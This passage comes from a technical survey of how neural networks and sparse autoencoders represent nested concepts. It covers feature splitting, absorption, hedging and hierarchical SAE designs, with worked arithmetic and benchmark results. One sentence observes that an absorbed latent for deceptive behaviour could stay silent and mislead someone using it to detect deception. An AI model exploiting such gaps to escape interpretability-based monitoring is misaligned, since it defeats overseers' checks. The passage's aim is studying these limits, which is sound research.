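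Park and colleagues tested this with another control, in which they shuffled the unembeddings so that each word had another word's vector. With full word lists, the shuffled vectors still passed the test, as the blegg example would suggest. Then they estimated every concept from a separate random 70% of its words, so that a mammal word used for "mammal" was often missing from the sample for "animal". The trained vectors still gave right angles, but the shuffled ones now had cosines of around −0.2.

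The blegg arithmetic predicts about that number. If all token vectors are perpendicular and the general concept has r times as many words as the specific one, sampling 70% of each gives a cosine of about

−0.3 / √(r − 0.4)

This is −0.24 when r is 2 and −0.19 when r is 3, both far larger in magnitude than the 0.02 or so expected from chance. The trained vectors do not show this penalty because animal words resemble each other, so a sample of animals points in much the same direction whether or not it includes a particular dog.

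On this test, the published controls answer much of the objection. An untrained matrix should fail once the word lists stop overlapping completely, and so should nonsense categories, whose words have nothing in common. But the test roughly measures whether mammals lie as far along the animal direction as animals do on average. A random selection of animals would also pass, so passing doesn't show that the model treats mammals as a distinct group nested within animals.

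Better evidence for nesting comes from comparing concepts at the same level. Park and colleagues found that concepts close together in WordNet, such as "mammal" and "bird", have similar vectors. Shuffling the unembeddings made the vectors for such concepts nearly perpendicular. The similarity can't come from overlap between the concepts' word lists, because few words name both a mammal and a bird.

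Word co-occurrence could also explain the right angles, without any measurement error. Nava and Wyart built artificial vectors from their co-occurrence formula alone and ran the 70% test on them. The differences were nearly perpendicular to the general concepts, though not exactly perpendicular even without noise.

The criticism is stronger against another finding by Park and colleagues, that the vectors for "mammal", "bird" and "fish" form the corners of a flat-sided shape. Almost any small set of vectors in 2,048 dimensions forms such a shape, and the vectors for the critics' nonsense categories did too.

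### Where vision models miss the broad categories

Text contains many clues to taxonomy, because people tend to mention related things together. But in a photograph, a lizard on a leaf may have more colour and texture in common with a lettuce than with a horse. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) tested how well vision models capture broad and narrow categories, then trained them to capture both better.

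Their test uses sets of three images, from which people pick the odd one out. For a network, the researchers take the dot product of each pair of image vectors, and the image left out of the most similar pair counts as the network's choice. Guessing gives 33%. The researchers collected judgements from 473 people on three kinds of triplet, with five people judging each one, and called the dataset Levels. Their training method is called AligNet. The table shows how often the networks matched the majority choice:

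| Images in the triplet | Before training with AligNet | After | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| from three broad categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| all from one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| two from one category, one from another | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

A network can score higher than people because the last column compares each person with the majority of the other four, and one person's choice is noisier than a majority's.

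Before the extra training, a standard image classifier called ViT-B scored 36% on the broad categories, barely better than guessing. In Muttenthaler and colleagues' results, the models were reliably good only at telling when two images belonged to the same category and the third did not. Most also did badly on images from a single category, which does not fully fit the paper's description of vision models as good at similarity between closely related things and poor at broader relations.

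The theory of Saxe and colleagues suggests why a classifier might do so badly. ViT-B learned from labels that name one category per image. In the table of living things, that amounts to deleting "grows", "moves" and "has roots" and keeping only the properties that belong to a single item. Every pattern then has a singular value of 1, so the labels don't make the split between animals and plants stronger than any other. Any broad structure has to come from the images. DINOv2, a model trained on images without labels, had the best score on the broad categories before the extra training, at 57%. But it also learned from a different and larger set of images, so the labels may not be the only reason for the difference.

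AligNet adds the missing structure in stages. Muttenthaler and colleagues started from an existing collection of 4.7 million odd-one-out choices, which 12,340 people had made about images of 1,854 objects. They used these to adjust a "teacher", an existing network called SigLIP that had learned from images and captions. The adjustment was a single matrix and a constant applied to the network's output vectors:

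x′ = Wx + b

This raised the teacher's match with human choices from 44% to 62%. Noise in people's answers limits any model to about 67%. The researchers then used the teacher's vectors to sort the images of ImageNet, a large public collection, into 500 clusters. They drew ten million triplets, each with two images from one cluster and one from another, and recorded how likely the teacher was to group each pair. They then trained other vision models to reproduce those probabilities, with a penalty for moving far from their original weights.

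The matrix used to adjust the teacher can stretch some directions in its vectors, shrink others and mix them, but it can't extract anything new from an image. Much of the information needed to match people's judgments must therefore have been in the vectors already, with too little weight to affect the similarities. So a low score on the odd-one-out task doesn't prove that a network lacks information about broad categories. It may have a usable direction for "animal" that differences in colour and background outweigh.

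The training moved the vectors in the way a taxonomy would suggest. Images from the same narrow category tended to move closer together, images from the same broad category moved somewhat closer, and images from different broad categories moved apart. In ViT-B, images of lizards had been near those of some plants and fruits, and ended up near those of other animals. The models' uncertainty also became more like people's. On the broad categories, its correlation with how long people took to answer rose from between −0.01 and 0.18 to about 0.5.

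Muttenthaler and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two Google models, since replaced by newer versions, that handle both text and images. Both did about as well as the better vision models did before the extra training, or slightly better, but clearly worse than the AligNet models. Learning from language as well as images was not enough to match people's judgements.

None of the retrained models has a tree-structured architecture, and none received the taxonomy as labels. Muttenthaler and colleagues take this as evidence that hierarchical representations can arise in a system with no explicit hierarchy built in. But the training did supply a good deal of grouping, through the human choices and the clusters from which the triplets came. Changing the training signal strengthened hierarchical content that standard training had left weak, without a change in the architecture.

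The new structure was useful beyond the similarity tests. When the models had to classify images after seeing one labelled example of each class, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. On a set of natural photographs that networks often misclassify, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. These gains don't show how much hierarchy itself helps, because the teacher passes on everything it has learned about how people judge similarity, including their inconsistencies. The researchers say that a perfect match with human judgement may not always be desirable.

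## What a flat list of features does to nested concepts

A standard SAE cannot record that dogs are animals, but it still has to reconstruct the activations of a network that may represent both concepts. How it divides the activation for a dog among its latents depends on the number of latents and how heavily training penalises their use.

### From general latents to specific ones

Bricken and colleagues found that a larger dictionary sometimes has several narrow latents where a smaller one has a single broad latent, an effect called feature splitting. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) cites Bricken and colleagues' example of a latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as text. A larger dictionary had three latents instead, for letters in base64, digits in base64, and base64 that encodes ordinary text.

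Splitting is often harmless. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an SAE with one latent for tokens that start with a lower-case "l" and another for those that start with a capital "L". They built a detector for the letter from the SAE's latents and scored it by F1, which combines the share of its detections that are right with the share of true cases it finds (1 is perfect). Adding the second latent raised the score by about 0.08, and each further latent added less than 0.01. Anyone who wants a general entry for the letter can combine the two.

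In a worse outcome, the general latent remains and looks intact but no longer fires on some cases it should cover. Chanin and colleagues named this problem "feature absorption".

### Why sparsity causes absorption

Suppose a network represents animals with a unit vector **a** and what distinguishes dogs from other animals with a perpendicular unit vector **d**. The activation for a dog is **a** + **d**, and the activation for any other animal is **a**.

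A dictionary with one latent for each direction describes this correctly. On a dog, both latents have the value 1, so the sparsity penalty is 2 (leaving out the factor λ). But the SAE can do better by changing the dog latent's direction to (**a** + **d**)/√2, which also has length one. With a value of √2, or about 1.41, that latent rebuilds the whole dog by itself:

√2 × (**a** + **d**)/√2 = **a** + **d**

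The animal latent now has to be zero on dogs. Its encoder direction can be **a** − **d**, which gives 1 for other animals and 0 for dogs.

| Input | Separate latents: animal, dog | Penalty | After absorption: animal, dog | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| another animal | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| a dog | 1, 1 | 2 | 0, 1.41 | 1.41 |
| average, if a fifth of the animals are dogs | | 1.2 | | 1.08 |

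Both dictionaries reconstruct every input exactly, so they differ only in the penalty, which is lower for the one whose animal latent does not fire on dogs. Training can reach that dictionary gradually. If the dog latent includes a share δ of the animal direction, the penalty on a dog is (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²), which falls steadily from 2 to 1.41 as δ rises from 0 to 1. Chanin and colleagues prove a similar result without fixing the length of the directions, and the penalty on a dog then falls to 1.

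This works so neatly only because every dog is an animal. Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with four latents on four artificial features, one appearing in a quarter of the inputs and the other three in a twentieth each. The SAE recovered all four when they were independent, but learned the absorbed solution when one of the rarer features appeared only alongside the common one. When that rarer feature appeared without the common one 5% of the time, absorption was only partial, and the general latent fired at 0.67 instead of 1 on inputs with both features.

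Some SAEs limit how many latents can be active instead of penalising the size of their activations. Absorption also occurs in them, because representing a dog with one latent rather than two leaves room for another latent elsewhere.

If the dictionary had a merged latent for every kind of animal, the general animal latent would never fire, and absorption would have become splitting.

### The word "short"

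Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a real model using words that start with a given letter, because it is clear which words belong in each category. They gave Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and then asked for the first letter of a new word. They also trained a linear probe for each letter, a simple classifier that looks for one direction in the activations, to check whether the information was there for an SAE to find.

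In an SAE with about 16,000 latents, one latent seemed to stand for "starts with S", with an F1 score of 0.81. It fired on most words that start with S but not on "short", although a probe detected the "s" and the model could spell the word. A latent for the word "short" fired instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of the main latent's similarity. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it supplied about as much of the "starts with S" direction as the main latent would have.

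The researchers then tested whether the model used this information. Switching off the "short" latent lowered the correct letter's score, relative to the average score of the incorrect letters, by more than 6. No other latent had an effect as large as 0.5. When they removed the part of the "short" latent that lay along the probe's direction and repeated the test, the effect almost disappeared. So the model relied on the "starts with S" direction, which the SAE had made part of the "short" latent.

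Researchers often label a latent by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly. They would label this latent "starts with S" and miss the exception. The same gap would matter much more in a latent for deceptive behaviour, because someone using it to detect deception could mistake its inactivity for evidence that there was none.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in all of the several hundred language-model SAEs they tested, with more of it in wider and sparser ones. Their count is probably too low. They counted a case only if the main latents were inactive and a single other latent had by far the largest effect. They also stopped at layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by layer 18 attention has moved the spelling information to another token.

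First letters are an odd stand-in for knowledge about the world, and absorption rates measured on them may not carry over to concepts such as animals or cities. *Tree SAE* (2026) still uses the first-letter test to measure both splitting and absorption, and *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends it to families of concepts.

### Why a smaller dictionary does not help

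Narrow dictionaries absorb less than wide ones but have the opposite problem. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that their latents mix in parts of features that have no latent of their own.

Take the same animals, a fifth of them dogs, and allow the SAE only one latent, which reads and writes along a single direction. If that direction is exactly **a**, the SAE rebuilds other animals perfectly and misses **d** on every dog, for an average squared error of 0.2. If the direction tilts towards **d** by an angle θ, the average error is

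0.8 sin²θ + 0.2(1 − sin 2θ)

This has a minimum of 0.15 at about 13°. The best single latent is therefore roughly four parts animal to one part dog, so it adds a small amount of the dog feature to every cat. When Chanin and colleagues trained a one-latent SAE on features in these proportions, the latent combined them in about the same ratio.

A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't prevent this mixing. Every dog is an animal, so adding some of the dog feature to the animal latent doesn't make that latent fire on more inputs. Mixing also occurs between features that aren't nested. When two features tended not to occur together, the latent for one included a negative component of the other.

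To measure hedging in language models, the researchers added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training it alongside an unextended copy. If the old latents had been hedging, their directions should shift along those of the new latents as they lose the parts that the new latents now represent. In one trial with a single added latent, the new latent tracked links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most of that direction tracked "rel", a piece of the code for such links. Hedging was far worse in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it never reached zero at any size tested, from 128 to 65,536 latents.

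Shrinking a dictionary to reduce absorption therefore increases hedging. The strength of the penalty also affects which level of a hierarchy an SAE represents. Zhang (2026), in *HiPACE*, considers an input on which k related concepts are active together, such as apple, banana and pear. Each consists of a shared "fruit" direction and a remainder of length α. If every active latent costs λ, using only the shared direction is cheaper than using k separate latents when

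λ > α²k/(k − 1)

For three fruits and α = ½, the threshold is 0.375, above which the fruits merge into one entry. Zhang calls this absorption too, though here the general concept absorbs the specific ones. The network is the same above and below the threshold, so whether "apple" gets its own entry can depend on a number the researcher chose.

### Stitching dictionaries together

Bricken and colleagues raised the possibility that a large enough SAE would find a network's true features. Leask and colleagues tested a version of this idea. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its members don't break down into smaller units).

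Their test for completeness, SAE stitching, adds latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If adding a latent reduces the reconstruction error, it carries information the smaller SAE lacked, and they call it novel. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already covered that information and the reconstruction now includes it twice, so the latent has to replace its counterparts. Testing every combination would take too long, so the researchers sorted latents by how closely their directions matched any in the smaller SAE, which predicted the effect on error fairly well.

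One study compared SAEs of different sizes trained on GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI. Of the 1,536 latents in one SAE, 657 had no close match in an SAE half its size. One of these fired on the phrase "make sure". On inputs where it fired, the smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher than on other inputs, while the larger SAE's error was 0.29 higher. The smaller SAE was missing some features altogether, which feature splitting alone would not explain.

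Other latents in the larger SAEs each resembled several latents from the smaller SAEs. If a network represents three colours and three shapes, six latents are enough to describe any coloured shape, with two active at a time. A dictionary with room for nine can give each combination its own latent, so that only one is active for "blue square". The saving is the same as for the dog, 1.41 instead of 2, although blue is not a kind of square. With enough spare latents, sparsity can therefore produce compound entries even when the concepts are not nested.

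Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions of the first to see whether real latents are compounds. This meta-SAE described 49,152 directions using 2,304 latents, with about four latents for each direction. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, German, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. The capital-E part is what we would expect if the Einstein latent had absorbed a first-letter feature. GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time when given descriptions of its parts, compared with 20% for guessing.

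Leask and colleagues conclude that small SAEs are incomplete and large ones are not atomic, so no single size gives canonical units. They advise choosing a size to suit the task, and are unsure whether canonical units exist. They tested two small models and no very large SAEs.

The evidence against completeness is stronger than the evidence against atomicity. The meta-SAE accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions, and the remaining 45% may include whatever is specific to Einstein. Finding "scientist" inside the Einstein latent also doesn't show that the network builds its representation of Einstein out of parts. In the worked example, the network has a separate direction **d** for dogs, but the SAE mixed **a** into it.

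### What a correct list can leave out

Better training might remove all these faults, but *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that even a perfect list would leave something out. In its thought experiment, an SAE rebuilds every activation exactly and has a clear, accurate description for each of its 100 million features. You give the descriptions to a colleague, who uses them to build a new activation space. Superposition requires only that the directions be nearly perpendicular, perhaps with some allowance for features that occur together, so your colleague places them at random within those limits.

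According to the essay, a model could do less with the copy because the positions of the features carry information. The days of the week lie on a circle in the right order, but seven separate descriptions would not capture that arrangement. Maps of feature directions show elaborate clusters, and latents produced by splitting tend to lie near each other. Providing the SAE's weights would reproduce these positions but, like providing the network's own weights, would not explain them.

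Feucht and colleagues' results on months showed that whether the network uses a particular arrangement is a separate question. The essay also gives little support for a tree. It describes a tree built from feature splitting as the nearest thing to a theory of where features lie, but adds that a tree can hardly explain a circle.

Another objection is that some knowledge may not be stored as features at all. The "strong feature hypothesis" is critics' name for the view that a network's whole computation consists of operations on directions, each with a meaning that people can understand. If that were true, a long enough list of features would describe the network completely. But a chess program that chooses one move over another after searching 200 moves ahead may contain no variable that stands for the reason, even though it acts on the difference between the moves. Its knowledge is tacit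 and spread over the whole procedure.

Even where features exist, a list of them may explain little. A feature for Arabic text could depend on the alphabet alone or on grammar as well, and the label "Arabic" doesn't show which. Other variables may make sense only within a procedure, such as a count of how many times a step has run.

The critics accept that networks represent many things as directions, and the chess example does not show that, for instance, a language model's goals are tacit. The objection matters most for plans to certify a model as safe by checking every entry in its dictionary. It applies equally to a hierarchical dictionary, because grouping entries under headings does not add missing ones.

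### The case for a flat list

A flat list has the advantage of assuming less. An SAE that must arrange its latents in a tree will return a tree for the days of the week as readily as for mammals, and a researcher would then have to work out which branches came from the network and which from the method. A flat dictionary leaves open whether the concepts form a hierarchy. But it still assumes that the sparsest description is the best one, and absorption follows directly from that assumption.

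Relations that the list omits may also be recoverable afterwards. Absorption makes it unreliable to check which latents fire together, since an animal latent that never fires on dogs will not appear connected to them. But absorption also leaves a trace in the weights. In the worked example, the dog latent's direction contains **a**, while the encoder for the animal latent contains −**d**. *A is for Absorption* suggests that researchers could use this mismatch to reconstruct hierarchies, but warns that it might have other causes. The trace can also be weak, as the cosine of 0.12 for "short" shows.

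Some of the structure that a flat list misses is curved, and a hierarchy would miss it too. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied concepts such as years, colours and temperatures in Llama-3.1-8B. The activations for each concept lay on a curved shape with few dimensions, called a manifold. Moving an activation along this shape changed the model's output smoothly. For weekdays, this smooth change is weak evidence of a continuous scale, because the odds can shift gradually from Wednesday to Thursday even if the points in between mean nothing. Gupta and colleagues found no sign that those points have a meaning.

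An SAE could represent a circle compactly, with a few latents that together span its plane, or it could tile the circle, with each latent covering one stretch. Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of SAE and found a mixture of the two, in which many overlapping latents shared each shape. Among the latents for calendar years, some fired on a particular final digit, and so fired again every ten years, while others carried information about the decade.

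Feature splitting is imperfect evidence of hierarchy, because a growing dictionary can cut a curve into shorter pieces as well as divide mathematics into algebra and geometry. When a latent for the 1990s splits into latents for single years, the result looks like a category with members but loses the order of the years.

Bhalla and colleagues tried to recover each shape by grouping the latents that represent its pieces. Comparing the latents' directions did not work, because latents for neighbouring pieces of a curve can point in quite different directions. Comparing when they fire worked better. The researchers fitted an Ising model to estimate how strongly each pair of latents affects each other's chance of being active, after accounting for the rest. Latents that consistently fire together or consistently exclude each other can belong to the same shape.

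The method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, none of which the researchers had specified in advance. It also found a group they had not known about, for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. But latents that respond to several unrelated things blur the groups, and Bhalla and colleagues describe the approach as a workaround until methods exist for finding whole shapes from the start.

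## Decompositions with a hierarchy built in

Grouping latents after training cannot repair a general latent that training has already damaged, so several research groups have changed the training to give the dictionary levels. Some only reward an SAE for keeping general latents alongside specific ones, and researchers still have to work out which specific latents belong under which general ones. Others build these links into the architecture, so that a latent for terriers can fire only if the latent above it does.

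For each input, most of these methods keep only a fixed number of the strongest latents, often around 50. The usual baseline is a TopK SAE, which does the same without a hierarchy.

### Nested dictionaries

A Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian dolls, puts its latents in order and makes the beginning of the list work by itself. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one with 65,536 latents. The first 2,048 had to rebuild each activation as well as they could alone. So did the first 6,144, the first 14,336, the first 30,720 and finally the whole list. Apart from a small term that revives unused latents, the loss is the sum of the five errors:

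loss = ‖x − x̂₂₀₄₈‖² + ‖x − x̂₆₁₄₄‖² + … + ‖x − x̂₆₅₅₃₆‖²

Here x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents. An early latent contributes to every term, so it does best if it is useful on many inputs, while a late one contributes only to the last terms and can specialise.

The earlier example of dogs and animals shows why this discourages absorption. Other animals have the activation **a**, dogs have **a** + **d**, and a fifth of the animals are dogs. Suppose the animal latent comes first and has to reconstruct every input alone as well as together with the dog latent. On each dog, the animal latent's squared error alone is 1 if it fires, because it misses only **d**, and 2 if it has stopped firing on dogs, because it misses everything. Full absorption therefore adds 0.2 to the average error and reduces the average penalty by about 0.12λ, so it lowers the total loss only if λ is above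 about 1.7. In an ordinary SAE, it lowers the loss for any λ above zero.

Hedging is harder to avoid, because the first latent is again in the position of an SAE that is too small. If its direction tilts from **a** towards **d** by an angle θ, the two reconstructions have a combined average error (leaving out the penalty) of

1.6 sin²θ + 0.2(1 − sin 2θ)

The second reconstruction roughly halves the tilt, from 13° for the SAE with a single latent to about 7° at its lowest.

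On Gemma-2-2B, with an average of 40 latents active per token, Bussmann and colleagues measured an absorption rate of 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE, compared with 0.49 for a comparable flat SAE. The Matryoshka SAE needed only one latent to capture a first letter, instead of the flat SAE's three. However, it explained 70% of the variance in the activations rather than 72%, and took about 50% longer to train.

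They also looked at a small model trained on children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on female words such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had a latent of its own. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had a latent for Lily and another for female names in general, and the general one fired on "Lily" too.

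The list is still ordered, but its entries are not linked, so nothing in it connects "Lily" to female names. The order may also differ between dictionaries. Martin-Linares and Ling (2025), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that nested training does not guarantee the same features across training runs or levels of sparsity.

Another version, by Zaigrajew and colleagues, nests the number of active latents instead of the dictionary. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, trained it to rebuild each input from its 64 strongest latents, from its 128 strongest, and so on up to all 6,144:

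loss = 8‖x − x̂₍₆₄₎‖² + 7‖x − x̂₍₁₂₈₎‖² + … + 1‖x − x̂₍₆₁₄₄₎‖²

No latent has a fixed level here. A latent that ranks hundredth on an input is still trained on that input, whereas a TopK SAE with a limit of 64 would set that latent to zero. Training therefore still encourages a general latent to fire when a specific one pushes it out of the top ranks.

Li and Ren, in *Unlocking Hierarchical Concept Discovery in Language Models Through Geometric Regularization*, instead divide the latents into separate groups and give each group its own sparsity penalty. The penalties change by a constant factor from one group to the next. In the version Grandien and colleagues tested, the smallest group had the lightest penalty, so its latents could fire often.

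### Latents that need an active parent

Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, make the links explicit. Their design follows the geometry of Park and colleagues, in which "mammal" is "animal" plus a perpendicular vector. An ordinary SAE forms the top level, and each of its latents has a small SAE of its own. The reconstruction is a sum over the active top-level latents j:

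x̂ = Σ (zⱼdⱼ + Uⱼ SAEⱼ(Vⱼx))

The term zⱼdⱼ is the usual contribution of a latent, its activation times its direction. The matrix Vⱼ reduces the activation to a few dimensions (four or eight in the main experiments), the small SAE picks a single child from its 16 or 64, and Uⱼ translates the result back. The main part of the loss is

‖x − x̂‖² + 0.1‖x − x̂_top‖²

where x̂_top uses the top level alone. Without the second term, the top-level latents might do no more than switch their children on. Two smaller terms encourage sparsity and discourage duplicates. The extra levels cost little computation because only the children of active parents have to run, and just 32 parents are active at a time.

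Muchane and colleagues trained this SAE on a billion activations from Gemma-2-2B on Wikipedia text in many languages. It reconstructed activations better than a flat SAE with as many latents as this one had at its top level, and it showed less feature absorption. Its latents also depended less on the language of the text. When the same sentence was given in English and French, the two versions shared an average of about 3.8 of their eight strongest latents on the last token, compared with 3.1 for the flat SAE.

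The evidence that the levels reflect relations in meaning is weaker. The gate forces a parent to be active whenever its child is, so the two firing together doesn't show that their meanings are related. Muchane and colleagues rely mainly on examples. Some are convincing, such as a parent latent for marriage with child latents for divorce and engagement. Others mix different kinds of relation. One parent responds to the Bay Area and has a child for Stanford, which is a place in the Bay Area rather than a kind of Bay Area.

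*Digging Deeper* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) uses a similar gate, called HiSAE, in models that explain their predictions through labelled concepts. People label only the broad concepts, and HiSAE searches the model's representations of them for two narrower levels. On artificial kitchen scenes, it found ingredients, such as apples, and varieties, such as red apples. A model trained on the discovered concepts scored an average of 0.80 for ingredients and 0.79 for varieties. The score is the chance of ranking an image that contains the concept above one that does not, so guessing gives 0.5. The averages include only concepts for which the researchers found a match scoring above 0.7, though most varieties had such a match in every run.

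*Tree SAE* extends the gate to as many as four levels and trains each level, together with those above it, to reconstruct the input. During training, it periodically reassigns children that have stopped firing to parents that fire often or leave large errors. Many latents still go unused, which the paper attributes to the rigidity of the tree.

### Explaining what remains

Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, leave the dictionary alone and change how an SAE chooses its active latents. An ordinary encoder computes them all at once. Matching pursuit finds them one at a time:

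1. Set the remainder r equal to the activation x.
2. Find the latent whose direction dᵢ has the largest dot product with r.
3. Give that latent the activation zᵢ = dᵢ · r, and subtract zᵢdᵢ from r.
4. Go back to step 2, and stop after a set number of rounds.

Each subtraction leaves a remainder perpendicular to the direction just used, so the next latent has to capture something new. Suppose the animal part of an input is stronger than the dog part, as in 2**a** + **d**. If the dictionary has one latent for **a** and one for **d**, the animal latent is selected first and the dog latent then refines it, as it should in a hierarchy.

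But matching pursuit picks the latent that best matches the input, which may not be the most general one. Suppose the dictionary has an animal latent, **a**, and a merged latent for whole dogs, (**a** + **d**)/√2. On an ordinary dog, **a** + **d**, the animal latent scores 1 and the merged one scores 1.41. The algorithm picks the merged latent, which leaves no residual, so the animal latent does not fire. Matching pursuit can use a good hierarchical dictionary, but it does not rule out one with absorption.

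Tests on GPT-2 Small in *Tree SAE* fit this. Of the four kinds of SAE compared, matching pursuit reconstructed the activations best but showed clearly more splitting and absorption than a TopK SAE.

### Coarse and fine versions of the same thing

Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Atoms to Trees*, treat feature splitting as a clue to the hierarchy instead of a defect. They train four SAEs together, with 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 latents, and each one has to rebuild the whole activation. Every 5,000 training steps, each latent takes as its parent the latent in the next smaller SAE with the most similar encoder direction. The 20% with the poorest matches get no parent, so the result is a forest of separate trees. For each parent, the loss includes

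0.01 × ‖parent's contribution − sum of its children's contributions‖²

Training also occasionally replaces a parent with its children at random while the SAE reconstructs an activation, which pushes the two towards being interchangeable.

Parent and child latents in the forest are therefore alternatives, like a country on a small map and its regions on a larger one. In the design of Muchane and colleagues, they add up, so a dog is the animal latent plus a correction. In the forest, the animal latent reconstructs a dog roughly, as **a**, and the dog latent in a larger SAE reconstructs it more fully, as **a** + **d**. These contributions differ by **d** even when the latents match well in meaning, so a heavy weight on the extra term would penalise child latents for being specific.

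On Gemma-2-2B, one of the trees starts with a latent for references to time. It splits into daily and longer timescales, and the daily branch splits again into "today" and "tonight", the word "day", and parts of the day. A language model rated more parent-child pairs of latents as valid in the forest than among separately trained SAEs linked in the same way afterwards. The largest dictionary scored 0.92 on absorption (higher is better), against 0.84 for a separate SAE of the same size, and the two explained almost the same share of the variance. However, no gate prevents a child from firing without its parent, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that this sometimes happens.

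### A common test on images

Each of these papers uses its own measures to evaluate its method. Grandien and colleagues drew up a common set of requirements and applied them to six kinds of SAE. They count any more specific aspect of a parent as its child, so "tennis racket" can be a child of "tennis". This is broader than a taxonomy, where a child must be a kind of its parent.

| Requirement | How the test measures it |
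|---|---|
| A latent stands for something recognisable | how similar the images that activate it are |
| A child is more specific than its parent | whether the child's images resemble each other more than the parent's do |
| Children of one parent belong together | how similar their strongest images are |
| An active child has an active parent | how often the parent is active when the child is |
| The parent is usually at least as strong as the child | how often this holds when both are active |
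| An active parent often has an active child | how often at least one child is active when the parent is |
| Parent and children grow stronger together | the correlation between the parent and its strongest child |

Grandien and colleagues trained the SAEs on the outputs or internal activations of three networks that process images. CLIP learned from captioned images, DINOv2 learned from images alone, and Gemma-4 E2B is a recent Google model that handles text and images. Each SAE had about 6,144 latents, with 64 active at a time.

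Only the SAE of Muchane and colleagues states its own links. For the others, the researchers linked two latents if one was active at least 90% of the time when the other was, giving more weight to strong activations. A latent could have several parents. They then removed very small groups, latents with a huge number of children, and links that merely skipped a level. These are the results for CLIP, averaged over three training runs:

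| SAE | Latents in the hierarchy | Parents | Latents at the third level or deeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK (flat) | 2,120 | 225 | 80 |
| Groups with different penalties | 974 | 168 | 3 |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionaries | 1,012 | 99 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | 3,341 | 1,372 | 1,147 |
| Muchane and colleagues' design | 6,137 | 361 | 0 |
| Matching pursuit | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the hierarchies were shallow. The flat SAE did surprisingly well. About a third of its latents were in a hierarchy, and the children were mostly more specific than their parents and similar to each other. But parents were often active without any active child, and when both were active, their activation strengths did not match well.

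Nested dictionaries improved the firing, but many of their latents were too abstract to show a clear step from general to specific. Only nested sparsity gave a substantially deeper graph, and it did so for all three networks. One of its trees has birds at the top, chickens below them, and roosters, hens and eggs below those. However, the depth is partly repetition. About 1,700 of its latents on CLIP, mostly at the lower levels, had a sibling that fired with them in more than half the cases where either fired. Specificity rose clearly from the first level to the second but hardly at all after that.

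In Muchane and colleagues' design, parents and children fired together, as the gate guarantees, but the levels had almost no meaning. Children nearly always scored as less specific than their parents on the test, whereas by chance about half would score as more specific. The cause seems to be poor child latents rather than an inverted hierarchy. For example, one parent responded to scenes of nature and pollution, but the images for one of its children had nothing recognisable in common. The test counts a latent with such a random collection of images as very general.

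This result may not apply to the SAEs that Muchane and colleagues trained, which had up to about 16,000 parents and worked on text. The tested version had 361 parents, each with 16 children, and worked on images. With so few parents, each has to cover a great deal, which might leave its children with no coherent topic to divide, though nobody has tested that explanation.

The empty graph for matching pursuit also depends on how the researchers built the graphs. They linked only latents that fired together, and similar latents seldom do so under matching pursuit, because once the algorithm has subtracted one, the others have little left to explain. When the researchers instead linked latents by how closely their activations matched on the inputs where one of them fired, the graph was no longer empty, but only 3% of its links led to a more specific child.

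For five of the six SAEs, then, the test results depend on both the dictionary and the linking method. The test also covers only images, and its measures are automatic. The two measures of structure gave sensible results on ImageNet's human-made hierarchy of categories, where 94% of links led to a more specific category. But similarity between image vectors is only a stand-in for human judgement, and Grandien and colleagues recommend using the measures alongside human inspection.

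### When a strong child weakens its parent

A link requires the parent to be active on nearly all of the child's inputs, which rules out most ordinary absorption. Grandien and colleagues found a subtler version, soft absorption, in which both latents fire but the parent's activation weakens as the child's grows.

Suppose a dog's activation is **a** + s**d**, where **a** is the animal direction, **d** is the direction that distinguishes dogs from other animals, and s is how strongly that dog shows the distinction. The dog latent has absorbed a small share of the animal direction and points along 0.3**a** + **d**. It therefore supplies 0.3s of **a**, and the animal latent must supply the remaining 1 − 0.3s to reconstruct the activation exactly.

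| Strength of the dog feature, s | Animal latent | Dog latent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 1.04 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 2.09 |

The animal feature is equally present in all three rows. Checking only whether the animal latent is active would reveal no problem. But using the latent's strength to measure how clearly an input shows an animal would rank the most dog-like input as the least animal-like. If s rose above 3.3, the animal latent would switch off, which would be ordinary absorption.

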